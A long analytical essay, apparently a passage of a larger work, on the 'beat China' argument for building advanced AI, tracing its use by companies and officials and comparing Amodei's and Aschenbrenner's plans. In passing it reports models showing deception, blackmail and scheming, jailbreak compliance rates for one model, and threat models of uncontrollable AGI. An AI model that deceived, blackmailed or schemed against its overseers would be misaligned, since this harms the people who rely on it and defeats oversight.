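# The argument that democracies must build advanced AI before China, and what it does for the researchers who accept it

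## What the claim is and how it spread, 2017 to 2025

One of the main reasons people in the AI industry give for doing work they themselves call dangerous is that democracies must build advanced AI before China does. In May 2023 the chief executives of three leading AI companies, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, signed a one-sentence statement that listed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war, but their companies kept building AI. Two months later Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, warned a Senate subcommittee of "extraordinarily grave threats" to American security within two or three years, and also argued that a pause in American development would only hand AI's power to adversaries with different values (Abiri, *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, 2025).

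The reasoning is older than the worry about China. In May 2015 Sam Altman, who founded OpenAI later that year with Elon Musk and others, wrote to Musk that there was almost certainly no way to stop humanity from developing AI, and that if it was going to happen anyway, someone other than Google should do it first. The rival he named was American, and China first came up in OpenAI's correspondence two years later.

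### The chain of premises

Written out, the claim has four steps:

1. Advanced AI will decide which states hold power.
2. A rival state is trying to get it.
3. The rival would use it worse than we would.
4. So we must build it first.

"Advanced AI" can mean several things here. Frontier AI is the most capable general systems of the day, along with the work of building their successors. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that matches people across the full range of mental work, though definitions vary. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than people at nearly all mental tasks. Since September 2026 the US administration has used "Super Intelligence" as a name for all AI, a much wider sense. Compute is the computing power, mostly from specialised chips, needed to train and run any of these systems.

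The argument depends mostly on its first step, which in its strong form relies on a particular mechanism. Amadori, Behrens and colleagues (2025), in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, call the view behind it the "dominance doctrine". It holds that at some point AI systems will do most of AI research themselves. Progress would then stop depending on how many good researchers a country has, and the leader would pull further ahead until even a small initial lead became impossible to close. The leading state would apply the same systems to weapons, including cyberattacks that disable an enemy's means of retaliation, drone swarms, and missile defences good enough to undo nuclear deterrence. It could then disarm its rivals with little harm to itself. The usual name for this position is a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to let its holder dominate every rival, militarily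 or economically.

The argument is much weaker without the self-widening gap. AI might still matter the way electricity did, and a country that came second would lose money and some military edge, but probably not its independence. People who talk about "the AI race" often don't specify which version they mean.

The conclusion follows from the premises only with three further assumptions. The first is that the winner can control what it builds. Amadori and colleagues use this assumption to distinguish the dominance doctrine from what they call the extinction doctrine, whose adherents expect AI to become just as powerful, just as soon, but do not expect anyone to keep control of it. The second is that a faster programme is a better response to the rival's programme than alternatives such as a treaty or restrictions on the rival's chip supply. The third is that speeding up at home doesn't make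 the rival speed up too. An executive who signs a statement about extinction and then cites China as a reason to build advanced AI is betting that the danger is smaller if their own company builds it.

### 2017 and 2018: a Chinese plan, a sales pitch and a Senate hearing

In July 2017 China's State Council issued its New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan, which DigiChina soon translated into English (*Full Translation*, 2017). The China Justice Observer (2017) summarises the plan's goals as keeping pace with the world's advanced level by 2020, achieving a significant breakthrough in basic theory by 2025, and leading the world generally by 2030. Triolo and Goodrich pointed out in *From Riding a Wave to Full Steam Ahead* (2018) that Chinese technology companies had been investing heavily for years before the government set any targets. But the plan gave Americans an official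 goal with a date attached, and they have quoted the 2030 goal ever since.

OpenAI's founders were among the first. On 21 July 2017 Musk forwarded a news article about China's AI plan to Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, and wrote that the Chinese would do "whatever it takes" to obtain what OpenAI developed. "Maybe another reason to change course," he added. Brockman agreed and proposed a path: a non-profit until the end of 2017, a for-profit research and hardware company from 2018, and then a "Government project", dated "??". OpenAI (2024) published these emails during a legal fight with Musk, so they are one litigant's selection. As Musk's "another" suggests, the founders already needed money before they read about the plan. Brockman's notes from a meeting with Musk eight days earlier show them doubting that a non-profit was still the right structure, and Sutskever had just told Musk that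 AGI might take up to $10 billion in hardware.

That same year, Altman took a version of the argument to the US government. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, citing the New Yorker, reports that he warned American intelligence officials of a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and said OpenAI would need billions of dollars of public money to match it. One official later concluded that "it was just being used as a sales pitch." The alleged secret crash programme for AGI would go far beyond China's published goals, which concern the general level of Chinese AI.

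Mark Zuckerberg made a more modest claim in April 2018. The Senate had called him to testify because Cambridge Analytica, a firm that had worked for Donald Trump's campaign, had harvested data on tens of millions of Facebook users. When Senator Orrin Hatch asked what kind of legislation would help, Zuckerberg accepted that companies should get special consent for sensitive features such as face recognition, but said American firms had to be free to innovate in them, "or else we're going to fall behind Chinese competitors". He described Chinese internet companies to another senator as "a real strategic and competitive threat" (transcript, Office of Senator Dan Sullivan, 2018). Press photographs of his notes showed another line, prepared in case anyone raised breaking up Facebook: "break up strengthens Chinese companies."

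Quartz's *Zuckerberg's talking points* described this as a surprising turn from someone who had spent years courting Beijing, with lectures in Mandarin and a well-photographed jog through the smog. Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former Facebook executive, later went much further in Senate testimony, alleging that the company had worked "hand in glove" with the Chinese Communist Party on custom censorship tools. Meta, as the company is now called, disputes her account. Zuckerberg's factual point may still have been right, even though it was very convenient for him. VentureBeat judged the assessment reasonable, since the Chinese face-recognition firm SenseTime had just raised $600 million and its competitor Face++ had beaten Google, Facebook and Microsoft at an international computer vision competition the year before.

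### 2021 and 2022: a commission and the chip controls

By 2021 the argument had official standing. Congress had created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence in a 2018 defence bill, and members of Congress and the secretaries of defence and commerce chose its members, according to The Washington Times (2021). Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, chaired it. The commission's *Final Report* also lists Safra Catz of Oracle, Andrew Jassy of Amazon, Eric Horvitz of Microsoft and Andrew Moore of Google as commissioners. All four worked for companies that sold computing services that a bigger government AI programme would need.

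The commissioners wrote that China's "plans, resources, and progress should concern all Americans" and that the United States had to win. Defense One (2021) reported that they asked for $32 billion a year in non-defence research funding by 2026, and the vice chair, Robert Work, warned that the American military could lose its technical advantage within a decade. According to Transformer, they also asked for a five-fold rise in Pentagon spending on AI, closer ties between the Pentagon and commercial AI suppliers, and tighter controls on exports of chip-making equipment. But the commissioners also wrote that the race was not like the space race to the moon, and, as Klein reported in the South China Morning Post, they thought the United States could compete without ending joint research or cutting off all trade in technology.

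Defence contractors were making the same case to the same buyers. Alex Karp, who runs the military software company Palantir, said the choice was between America owning AI and its adversaries owning it. Alexandr Wang of Scale AI, which prepares data for training AI systems, told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times as much as the United States. The Pentagon's AI budget request rose from roughly $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024. In the same period, Scale won a $249 million defence deal, in 2022, and Palantir won contracts worth up to $10 billion. Transformer gathers these figures but does not show that the speeches led to the contracts.

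So far the people invoking China had mostly wanted money or freedom from rules. But in October 2022 the Biden administration restricted China's access to advanced chips and the equipment for making them, in order to hold back Chinese AI, even though this cost American companies sales. Transformer, citing a report in WIRED, traces the policy to a few officials who had overlapped at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a Georgetown University think tank, and at the White House science office. One of them, Jason Matheny, had served on Schmidt's commission and before that had researched threats to human survival at Oxford.

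ChatGPT appeared a month after the controls, and officials in Washington became more interested in the strong form of the argument, which held that AGI was near, that it might arrive suddenly, and that whoever had it first would keep a lasting lead. Amodei and Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, both published long essays making similar arguments in 2024.

### 2024 and 2025: California, the Action Plan and the chip dispute

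California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill, would have required companies to run safety tests on their most powerful models before releasing them. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website, stopsb1047.com, that urged Californians to contact their assembly members and warned that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". According to Responsible Statecraft, the firm's co-founder Marc Andreessen has said that policymakers in Washington favoured regulating AI until China came up, and then wanted American companies to succeed. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 that September, mainly on the ground that it singled out the largest models, so the veto is weak evidence that the China argument worked.

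President Trump revoked the Biden administration's executive order on AI on his first day back in office in January 2025. The Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model the same day, and David Sacks, then the White House's lead adviser on AI, said R1 showed that Trump was right to revoke the order. The day after the inauguration, Wang bought a full-page newspaper ad telling Trump that America "Must Win the AI War".

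The administration then asked for ideas for an AI Action Plan, and in March the companies said what they wanted. OpenAI's lobbyists mentioned China more than 30 times, by Transformer's count, and tied it to every proposal, including faster construction of data centres, more use of AI in government and looser copyright limits on training data. They also argued that state AI laws could weaken national security, and proposed a voluntary partnership with the federal government. Google wanted federal law to override state rules on frontier models. Anthropic also backed American "dominance". Its requests included energy for data centres and fewer procedural barriers to deploying AI, but also, as Abiri notes, a government able to assess powerful AI systems quickly.

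America's AI Action Plan came out in July 2025 with "Winning the Race" on its cover, as Phenomenal World's *Great Power Antinomies* (2025) reports. It calls for removing regulatory barriers, fast-tracking infrastructure, discouraging individual states from regulating AI, and speeding up government purchases of AI, especially by the Pentagon. Much of this matches what AI companies had asked for.

The administration reversed its predecessor's policy on chips, moving to let Nvidia and AMD sell certain AI chips to China in return for 15% of the revenue. This makes sense if one drops the strong version of the first premise. Sriram Krishnan, another White House adviser, called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction", and for Sacks winning meant a world that runs on American technology. On that view, selling chips to China keeps its companies as customers, but if AGI is close, the same sales could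 give China a dangerous capability. At a September 2025 event covered in Axios' *Race with China divides AI leaders, policymakers* (2025), the speakers all wanted to beat China but disagreed about whether to sell it chips. Amodei said that doing so was "mortgaging our future as a country". Lisa Su, AMD's chief executive, agreed that the most advanced chips should stay under control but saw an opportunity in spreading American technology.

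### The framing as an argument against regulation

Abiri's article is about one use of the race framing, which appears in the SB 1047 campaign and much of the Action Plan. Abiri, a law professor at Peking University's School of Transnational Law, calls it the "Regulation Sacrifice": the belief that a country gains more security by getting AI a month sooner than it could ever gain from oversight that makes AI less risky. Abiri identifies its high point as a ten-year ban on state AI regulation that the House passed in May 2025 but that never became law. Abiri takes the security argument on its own terms and examines what would have to be true for deregulation to make a country more secure, without asking whether the race is real.

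For the argument to hold, the American lead has to last. Abiri thinks it won't, and cites a performance gap between American and Chinese systems that fell from nine percent to two in thirteen months. Rules also have to slow companies down a lot. The evidence here is thinner, since by Abiri's account much of the research on regulation and innovation concerns environmental law, and it may not apply to AI. Finally, an unregulated sprint has to leave the country safer overall. Abiri argues that it would do the reverse, soon bringing more machine-made disinformation and weaker cyber defences, then easier access to biological weapons, and in the long run AGI that nobody can control.

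Supporters of the race would probably object most to the point about lasting leads. A lead of a few months may be worth little while people do the research, but on the dominance view it could be decisive once AI systems do it, as Aschenbrenner has argued. Benchmark gaps from 2024 can't refute that prediction, because it concerns a period that hadn't begun. But the objection makes control more urgent, because developers would understand their systems least during the months that matter most for winning.

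Abiri also conflates wanting to beat China with opposing regulation. Amodei warned about adversaries at a hearing on principles for regulation, but Abiri reads the warning as a push for acceleration. President Biden, in a farewell address that Abiri cites, said both that AI needed safeguards and that America, not China, must lead. Both parties want to win, and Democrats in Congress have argued that good guardrails would help. The step from "we must be first" to "we must have no rules" requires assuming that rules slow development more than their safety benefits justify, and the people who invoke China against regulation seldom defend that assumption.

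### Sincere belief or commercial interest

Many who made the argument asked for things that would benefit them, which makes it hard not to be suspicious. Facebook cited China to argue against its own breakup, and the contractors used their version to ask for more contracts. Nvidia makes chips and holds that America wins by "sharing our technologies with the world", while Anthropic, which sells no chips and competes with Chinese developers, wants them kept at home. Aschenbrenner started a hedge fund soon after publishing, and it now reportedly manages more than $1.5 billion, mostly in energy, chips and data centres. In a pitch quoted by Amadori and colleagues, Anthropic told investors that companies that train the best models of 2025 and 2026 "will be too far ahead for anyone to catch up", applying the dominance doctrine to firms instead of states as a reason to buy shares.

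Whittaker, Ahmed and Kak, writing for the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the big technology companies, see the "arms race" argument as a way to treat a few firms' interests as the nation's and so protect those firms from antitrust and regulation. Belsunces Gonçalves (2025) argues in *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* that promises about AGI hold investors' attention partly because nobody can check them now. The paper is a theoretical reading of public statements, and it can't show whether the speakers believed them.

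But sincere people would leave much the same evidence. Someone who honestly thinks the United States must lead in AI, and who runs an American AI company, will tend to see its growth as part of the national effort and ask the government to help. Musk's email about the Chinese plan was private, so he was not writing it to impress a senator. The industry also did not invent the framing alone. The researchers He and Heeks reviewed the literature on an "AI cold war" and concluded that the framing came largely from securitization, which means presenting an issue as a threat to survival so that exceptional measures become acceptable. They found that state officials and policy commentators did much of this. Even Zuckerberg's reversal has a partly innocent explanation, since China still blocked Facebook after his efforts to court it.

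Sincere belief would be easier to distinguish from self-interest if there were cases where the argument seriously harmed the people making it, but the record up to 2025 has few. The chip controls hurt Nvidia, but Nvidia didn't ask for them. Anthropic's support for the controls may well be sincere, but they also hold back its competitors. The official who thought Altman was making a sales pitch in 2017 was inferring his motive. Belief and self-interest may also not be separate explanations, because people are good at coming to believe what benefits them.

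The evidence is slanted too. Transformer and Abiri looked for uses of the China argument, and neither counts how often the same companies lobbied without it. Transformer's article draws on a forthcoming paper that its author wrote with colleagues including the outlet's editor, Shakeel Hashim, the journalist who told Responsible Statecraft that lobbyists talk about China "because it works". Transformer criticises the story behind the race policy, but its main funder also supported part of the network behind that policy. The article discloses that this funder is Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, which also funds the centre where the author is a resident journalist. The foundation gave OpenAI $30 million, and its founder and former chief executive joined Anthropic's staff in 2025. It also funded the Georgetown think tank and RAND, two of the institutions that Transformer credits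 with shaping Biden's chip policy, and a fellowship that placed AI specialists in government.

Transformer lists ties on the Trump side as well. Sacks was an investor in Palantir, Meta, Amazon and xAI, Krishnan had been a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, and Michael Kratsios, a third senior adviser, had been a managing director at Scale AI. Such ties are a reason to check a person's claims, but they are weak evidence of what that person believes. The people with these ties are also all executives, officials or funders. A researcher at one of these companies hears the same argument with no contract or copyright exemption at stake, and may accept it for reasons that don't appear in lobbying records.

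## The two main forms of the argument: a coalition of democracies and a government project

The two fullest written versions of the China argument came from people who had worked at AI companies. Leopold Aschenbrenner published *Situational Awareness* in June 2024, shortly after leaving OpenAI, and Dario Amodei published *Machines of Loving Grace* that October, while running Anthropic. Both thought AI might surpass people at most mental work within a few years and wanted democracies to have such AI first.

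Amodei and Aschenbrenner both want to keep advanced chips away from China and share the benefits of AI with countries that cooperate. Both also think a clear American lead would make AI safer and keep it out of the wrong hands. They disagree mainly about who builds it. In Amodei's plan, the entente strategy, private companies build it while a coalition of democracies gains a clear lead. Aschenbrenner expects a government-led project modelled on the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs.

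### Amodei's coalition of democracies

Amodei writes about "powerful AI", which he defines as AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields and can work for days or weeks without supervision. The compute used to train it can run millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed. He sums this up as "a country of geniuses in a datacenter".

In *Machines of Loving Grace* he asked what democracies should do about such a thing, and answered with an "entente", a word the RAND Corporation also uses for the idea. The physicist Max Tegmark, in *The Hopium Wars* (2024), a hostile reply, quotes the central passage at length. The plan goes roughly like this:

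1. Democracies form a coalition and secure their own supply chain.
2. They scale quickly, which means training larger and larger models.
3. They block or delay their adversaries' access to chips and chip-making equipment.
4. They use the resulting lead, which may be temporary, to achieve "robust military superiority".
5. They offer the benefits of powerful AI to more and more countries, in exchange for support for the coalition's strategy to promote democracy.
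6. Their worst adversaries, increasingly isolated, end up better off taking the same bargain and giving up the contest.

The coalition would use its military superiority to put pressure on other countries and offer them a share of AI's benefits as an incentive to cooperate. Amodei compares the offer to Atoms for Peace, the programme through which the United States shared civilian nuclear technology from the 1950s. If all goes well, the result would be an "eternal 1991", in which democracies keep the advantage they had when the Soviet Union collapsed.

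The last step is the hardest to believe, because it requires China's leaders to accept that they have lost and to trust that a coalition with overwhelming military force will keep honouring its side of the deal. The second step worries people who think AI is dangerous. Tegmark calls "scaling quickly" nerd-code for racing to build AGI, and the passage he quotes doesn't explain how the coalition would go fast and stay careful.

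### Why a tie is supposed to be worse than a lead

Amodei gave his account a few months later, in February 2025, just after DeepSeek had released R1. Jordan Schneider of ChinaTalk, a newsletter and podcast about China and technology, asked him how he had come to argue for export controls after warning about racing for years.

Amodei answered that the race is dangerous when it is close. If the United States and China are level at every stage, both have good reasons to keep pushing, because the technology has so much economic and military value. Anyone in America who proposes to test or restrict risky systems will hear that China would jump ahead. Although Amodei supports regulation, he told Schneider that this argument is "absolutely correct". But he thinks it holds because the race is close, and that the remedy is to make it less close.

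In his example, if America is two years ahead, it can spend six months making sure its own systems are safe and still be eighteen months ahead. If the two sides are level, it has no time to spare for this, and it also has to worry that the Chinese systems are unsafe.

A country can get the lead either by speeding up or by holding its rival back. Speeding up leaves less time to be careful, so Amodei prefers to rely as far as possible on holding China back, although he expects that "some amount of acceleration" will be necessary too. Chips matter so much to him because export controls are the only part of the plan that widens the gap without making American companies hurry.

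He didn't think a treaty could achieve the same thing. American companies can slow down together because they are all bound by the same law, but no such law binds the United States and China. He was willing to try for agreements and guessed that they might make things 10% safer. He said that getting more than that would require evidence of danger strong enough to convince both governments, and he told people who want a pause that producing it should be their "number one task".

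Amodei thought a lead of two years was the most that was possible, and even that would require stopping Chinese spies from stealing the best models during that time, which he called "quite challenging". He expected the critical period to come in 2026 or 2027, or by 2030 at the latest, so he was not very worried that China might make competitive chips of its own in 10 or 15 years. He also denied that the aim was to "crush our adversaries". Under his plan, American companies could rent AI to Chinese firms for work on cancer drugs but refuse requests about nuclear submarines, and the United States would eventually negotiate international rules from a position of strength.

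The weak point of Amodei's plan is that having a lead over China doesn't mean companies can use it to slow down. The lead belongs to several American companies that are also racing one another, and a company that stops for six months falls behind its American rivals long before it falls behind DeepSeek. The plan therefore needs a domestic law that makes them all slow down together, and the China argument has been one of the main arguments against such laws.

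### What Amodei and Anthropic changed in 2026

Amodei returned to the subject in January 2026 with a 38-page essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, which he shared in advance with the news site Axios (*Behind the Curtain*, 2026). The essay ranks the actors who might use powerful AI to seize or entrench power. The Chinese Communist Party comes first, because it combines strong AI companies, an autocratic government and an existing surveillance state. Democracies with advanced AI come second, and undemocratic countries that host large data centres come third. AI companies come fourth, which Amodei admits is "somewhat awkward to say" as the head of one.

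Dictators have always needed large numbers of people to carry out their orders, and some of those people refuse. Amodei puts democracies so high on the list because he thinks AI could remove the need for these people, in a democracy as much as anywhere else. He therefore adds a condition that was not in the 2024 passage: democracies should use AI for national defence in every way "except those which would make us more like our autocratic adversaries."

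He treats mass surveillance of a country's own citizens and mass propaganda aimed at them as flatly illegitimate. Existing law may not prevent such surveillance. He thinks the US government could probably record conversations in public places without violating the constitution, and AI could then transcribe all of them and work out who is loyal. Autonomous weapons and AI advice on strategy are harder cases for him because democracies may need both to defend themselves. With these, his main fear is "too small a number of 'fingers on the button'", so that a handful of people could run a drone army without anyone else's cooperation.

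The essay also contains his plainest statement of why he keeps building, though eight months later he was calling for a slowdown. He argues that if one company stops, others will build powerful AI nearly as fast, and if every company in the democracies stops, authoritarian countries will carry on. He sees no way to persuade those countries to stop or to enforce a deal. The most he hopes for is a "slight moderation", in which chip controls hold back the autocracies for a few years and the democracies "spend" that buffer on building more carefully. He adds that American policymakers have largely rejected even these proposals.

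In May 2026, Anthropic published a more official version, *2028*, which describes two scenarios. In the good one, the United States tightens its chip controls and stops Chinese companies from copying American models through distillation, which means training a model on another model's outputs. American systems are 12 to 24 months ahead in 2028. In the bad one, the United States leaves the loopholes open and Chinese models are only a few months behind. China may even come out ahead overall because it adopts AI faster in its economy and army.

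Anthropic repeats the case against a close race and adds some evidence that Chinese developers are less careful. Only three of 13 leading Chinese labs had published any safety evaluation results as of the previous year. When a US government testing centre used a common method of getting round safeguards, one version of DeepSeek's R1 complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for American models. These figures support the claim that an unsafe system is more likely to come from a Chinese lab today, but they don't show that those labs would stay careless with much more dangerous systems. The company itself reports that more and more Chinese researchers worry about safety.

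Two points in the paper are hard to reconcile with the earlier argument. Anthropic now objects to the word "race" because it suggests a finish line after which one side has won for good. But the paper also describes an advantage in compute turning into better algorithms and then into "a durable lead in AI itself", as models help build their successors. The side that fell behind would find it very hard to catch up, though this is not quite a finish line.

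The other problem is with the buffer. In the good scenario, America's lead is still growing in 2028, and nobody has used any of it for caution. Anthropic estimates the actual lead in May 2026 at "at least several months", and by Amodei's arithmetic from the year before, a six-month delay for safety might have used up all of it. The controls might create a bigger buffer later, but the strategy hasn't yet produced the safety benefit that was supposed to justify it.

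### Aschenbrenner's "Project"

Aschenbrenner starts from a more extreme claim about military power. In *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of the essay, he predicts that superintelligence would give its owner "complete dominance" over everyone without it. His example is the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and plenty of time to dig in, but the American-led coalition destroyed that army in a ground war of 100 hours. The coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost between 20,000 and 50,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks. Aschenbrenner attributes the result to a technological lead of 20 to 30 years.

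Superintelligence would let a country gain that kind of lead very quickly. He imagines billions of automated scientists making a century of progress in military technology in less than a decade. At ten years of progress per calendar year, a lead of two or three years would put a country 20 or 30 years ahead in technology, about the gap between the coalition and Iraq. He thinks even a lead of a few months could be decisive if progress speeds up suddenly enough.

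Unlike China, Iraq had no nuclear weapons. Aschenbrenner argues that superintelligence would beat those as well: better sensors would find the submarines, swarms of tiny drones would sabotage the missiles, and robot factories would build thousands of interceptors for each missile that got through. Amodei says only that he isn't "totally sure" the nuclear deterrent would hold. Aschenbrenner's scenario requires every part to work at once, since a handful of surviving warheads would still be a disaster for the attacker. It also requires factories and armies to absorb new designs nearly as fast as the AI produces them. He admits that nobody knows what frictions might slow things down, but he doesn't weaken his conclusion to reflect that.

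He made the same argument about safety before Amodei did. He argues that if the United States led by only two months, it would race through the most dangerous period with "no margin at all for safety". A two-year lead would let it stop for six months at a critical point, or move a large share of its compute to safety research.

He is blunter about treaties. He grants that the arms control of the 1980s worked, but thinks it worked because both sides kept thousands of warheads, so neither could gain much by cheating. A deal on superintelligence would be more like total disarmament, where the first country to cheat wins everything. So he wants the United States to wait until it is clearly going to win before it offers China a deal. China would accept American rules on safety and proliferation, and in return would get a share of the peaceful benefits and a promise of non-interference in its affairs.

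In *The Project*, the chapter that made the essay famous, Aschenbrenner predicts that the US government will have "some form of government AGI project" by 2027 or 2028. The government might work with the labs as the Pentagon does with Boeing or Lockheed Martin, without necessarily nationalising them. He envisions the leading labs merging "voluntarily" (his quotation marks), Congress paying trillions for chips and power, and a few hundred researchers moving to a secure site.

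He argues that no private company could keep out Chinese intelligence on its own, that startups have commercial incentives to skip safety work, and that hard decisions in a crisis need a real chain of command. He also thinks it would be crazy to leave weapons of this power to "random CEOs", who might be able to use them to overthrow the government. He compares this to letting Uber improvise the development of atomic bombs.

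Aschenbrenner insists that he is mainly describing what will happen, not recommending it. This is hard to take at face value, because in the same chapter he calls The Project "the only sane one" of the available options and urges the government to start early. *An AI Manhattan Project is Not Inevitable*, a reply on the Effective Altruism Forum, disputes the prediction. It grants that AGI is coming and will be essential to military competition, but denies that a government takeover follows. That seems logically right, since governments depend on plenty of essential technology that private firms design and own.

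Aschenbrenner ends the chapter by addressing the people who would do the work. He warns them of extreme vetting, constant monitoring and less freedom to leave, and tells them that "it will be our duty to serve the free world". His sign-off, "See you in the desert, friends", refers to Los Alamos, where the Manhattan Project's physicists built the atomic bomb.

### The commission, the Genesis Mission and Aschenbrenner's forecasts

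Five months later, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, made a similar proposal in its annual report, published on 19 November 2024. The first of its 32 recommendations was a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI, according to MeriTalk, a news site on government technology. The commission defined AGI as systems at least as good as people in every area of thought. It proposed multiyear contracts for leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies, according to a passage quoted in a comment on *U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission pushes Manhattan Project-style AI initiative*.

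The commission stressed partnership with private companies and gave no specific investment plan, according to a news report reproduced in *US government commission pushes Manhattan Project-style AI*. It wanted the urgency of the wartime Manhattan Project but not necessarily the state control that Aschenbrenner considered essential. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), a report on how to set up and protect such a project, credits Aschenbrenner's essay with bringing the idea into the mainstream, though that doesn't show that the commissioners got it from him.

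A year later President Trump used the same comparison. His order of 24 November 2025 launching the Genesis Mission describes an effort "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project" (Federal Register, 2025). But Genesis is a programme for using AI in science. Trump told the Energy Department to connect the national laboratories' computers and data in a shared research system, including a platform for AI-run experiments, according to the University of Washington's *WH Launches Genesis Mission for AI* (2025). The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Launches 'Genesis Mission'* (2025) gives the aim as doubling the productivity and impact of American science and engineering within a decade. The mission doesn't put the government in charge of building AGI, and the companies stay separate.

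By December 2026, most of Aschenbrenner's political predictions had not come true. Dubach reached a similar conclusion earlier that year in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, finding that the forecasts about computing and energy had held up well but that the political ones were mostly unfulfilled or had reversed. The closest thing to the predicted coalition is Pax Silica, a US-led grouping on supply chains. The economic strategy behind it includes rebalancing trade and blocking China's Belt and Road infrastructure programme, according to Gizmodo's *Trump Administration Wants to Achieve Pax Silica Through AI*.

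| What Aschenbrenner expected | His date | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Frightening demonstrations, such as AI that hacks critical systems by itself | Before the government steps in | Largely came true. Anthropic's Mythos Preview, from April 2026, can find and combine software flaws on its own |
| A sombre mood in Washington and open talk of an AGI Manhattan Project | Around 2026 or 2027 | Partly true. The talk began early, in 2024, and officials were more worried by autumn 2026 |
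| Leading labs merge into a national effort | Late 2026 to 2028 | Not so far. They are still competitors |
| Congress pays trillions for chips and power | Late 2026 to 2028 | Not so far. Private companies pay for most of the build-out |
| The core researchers move to a secure site | Late 2026 to 2028 | Not so far |
| Democracies pool their work on superintelligence | No firm date | Not so far. Pax Silica concerns supply chains |

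The window for Aschenbrenner's central prediction, a government AI project he called The Project, has barely opened, so it would be unfair to call it wrong. The frightening demonstrations he expected arrived roughly as he predicted, but they have not led to The Project. He also expected a government that understood the stakes to lock everything down, but Washington moved to sell more chips to China.

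### Who builds, who controls and what happens to the rival

In Amodei's version, the entente, existing companies build advanced AI. They compete under common rules and sell to the armed forces and intelligence agencies of democratic countries. In Aschenbrenner's version, The Project, the companies become one organisation. A researcher at Anthropic who believes in the entente is therefore already contributing through their job, while one who believes in The Project is waiting for the government to recruit them.

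Some positions fall between these two forms. In *Defense Against the AI Dark Arts* (2024), Zelikow, Cuéllar, Eric Schmidt and Jason Matheny want the United States and its allies to secure a "democratic advantage" in frontier AI. Schmidt chaired the national security commission on AI, and Matheny was a member. Companies would continue to build the technology, but in what the Hoover Institution's summary calls a "historic public-private partnership". As part of it, the government would also work out what America's most dangerous enemies could do with frontier AI and how to counter it.

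On control, each man has a good argument against the other's plan. Aschenbrenner points out that the special governance structures of AI labs "collapsed the first time they were tested", while courts, elections and the military chain of command have lasted for centuries. Amodei's worry that too few people would control the technology applies most strongly to a single project with a single chain of command. Aschenbrenner suggests requiring Senate confirmation for key officials, and he thinks allies could act as a check. But several companies now know how to build these systems and any of them can object, and a merged project would remove that safeguard.

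They also differ about China. Aschenbrenner writes about the Chinese Communist Party with far more hostility than Amodei does, yet the deal he would offer it includes non-interference in its affairs. Amodei sounds friendlier, but his coalition exists partly to promote democracy. In 2026 he also set out a stronger version of his view, without quite adopting it, in which autocracy is "simply not a form of government that people can accept" once powerful AI exists. A Chinese leader might find Aschenbrenner's offer easier to accept. If accepting the coalition's benefits means the end of Party rule, the last step of the entente strategy looks much less likely to work.

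### If nobody can control it

Tegmark objects that the winner of a race to AGI, unlike the winner of an ordinary arms race, would end up no better off than the loser. He calls it a "suicide race" because both sides lose if either builds a system that nobody can control. He thinks this is the likely result, since researchers are closer to building AGI than to controlling it. He argues that most of what companies call alignment trains models not to say bad things but does little to change their goals. He challenges anyone who disagrees to publish a plan for controlling AGI.

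His alternative is to go "full steam ahead" with AI tools that people can control and to hold back all other AI until it meets a safety standard. Regulators already set such standards in other industries. For example, he says the permitted failure rate of a jet engine is below 0.0001% per hour. He wants a comparable figure for AGI before anyone deploys it, and in risky cases before anyone develops it. Each country would adopt these standards for its own sake, as countries do for medicines. The United States and China could then coordinate and press everyone else to follow.

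If Tegmark is right about control, the entente and The Project both fail, however bad the Chinese government is. So the disagreement is largely about probabilities. An early commenter on his post suggested that the crux is whether loss of control is a bigger danger than permanent dictatorship. The commenter guessed that Amodei would put the odds of AI catastrophe at 5 to 25%, and the odds of lasting authoritarianism at 50 to 75% if nobody acts to prevent it. Someone who held those estimates and thought the two outcomes about equally bad would have a reason to build first. Tegmark would not, because he considers it "highly unlikely" that anyone will solve the control problem in time at the present pace.

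Amodei replies that people who think disaster is inevitable have mistaken "a vague conceptual argument" for proof, and that AI systems in practice are messier and less single-minded than the theory assumes. This is a good reply to the claim that loss of control is certain. It is weaker against Tegmark, whose argument only requires loss of control to be likely, and Amodei himself says that companies have seen deception, blackmail and scheming in their models and that training them is "more an art than a science".

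The better reply to Tegmark is that a lead gives a country more time to work on the control problem. Nobody knows how long that problem will take, and a country two years ahead can spend longer on it than one level with its rival. This reply holds up if the lead is long and the leader uses it, but it is weak if the lead is several months and there is no agreement to slow down, which is roughly the situation Anthropic's own paper described in May 2026. There could also be more time if AGI takes longer to arrive. A writer for Lawfare argued that desperate measures to win by 2027 would be unnecessary if AGI were a decade away, but progress since then has made a decade much harder to count on.

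The two sides also make opposite assumptions about China. Tegmark says that an American race "virtually guarantees" a Chinese one, so China might match American restraint. Amodei says that authoritarian countries would "simply keep going" if the democracies stopped. The case for racing depends heavily on which of them is right, but neither gives much evidence about what Chinese leaders want.

### Rivals who would rather sabotage than lose

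Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, made a different objection in *Superintelligence Strategy* (March 2025), written with Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang. Schmidt and Wang are surprising co-authors, given the report of Schmidt's commission and Wang's newspaper ad less than two months earlier. The three still want the United States to compete hard with China in chips and military AI, but they oppose a bid for monopoly on superintelligence and criticize the idea of a Manhattan Project in particular.

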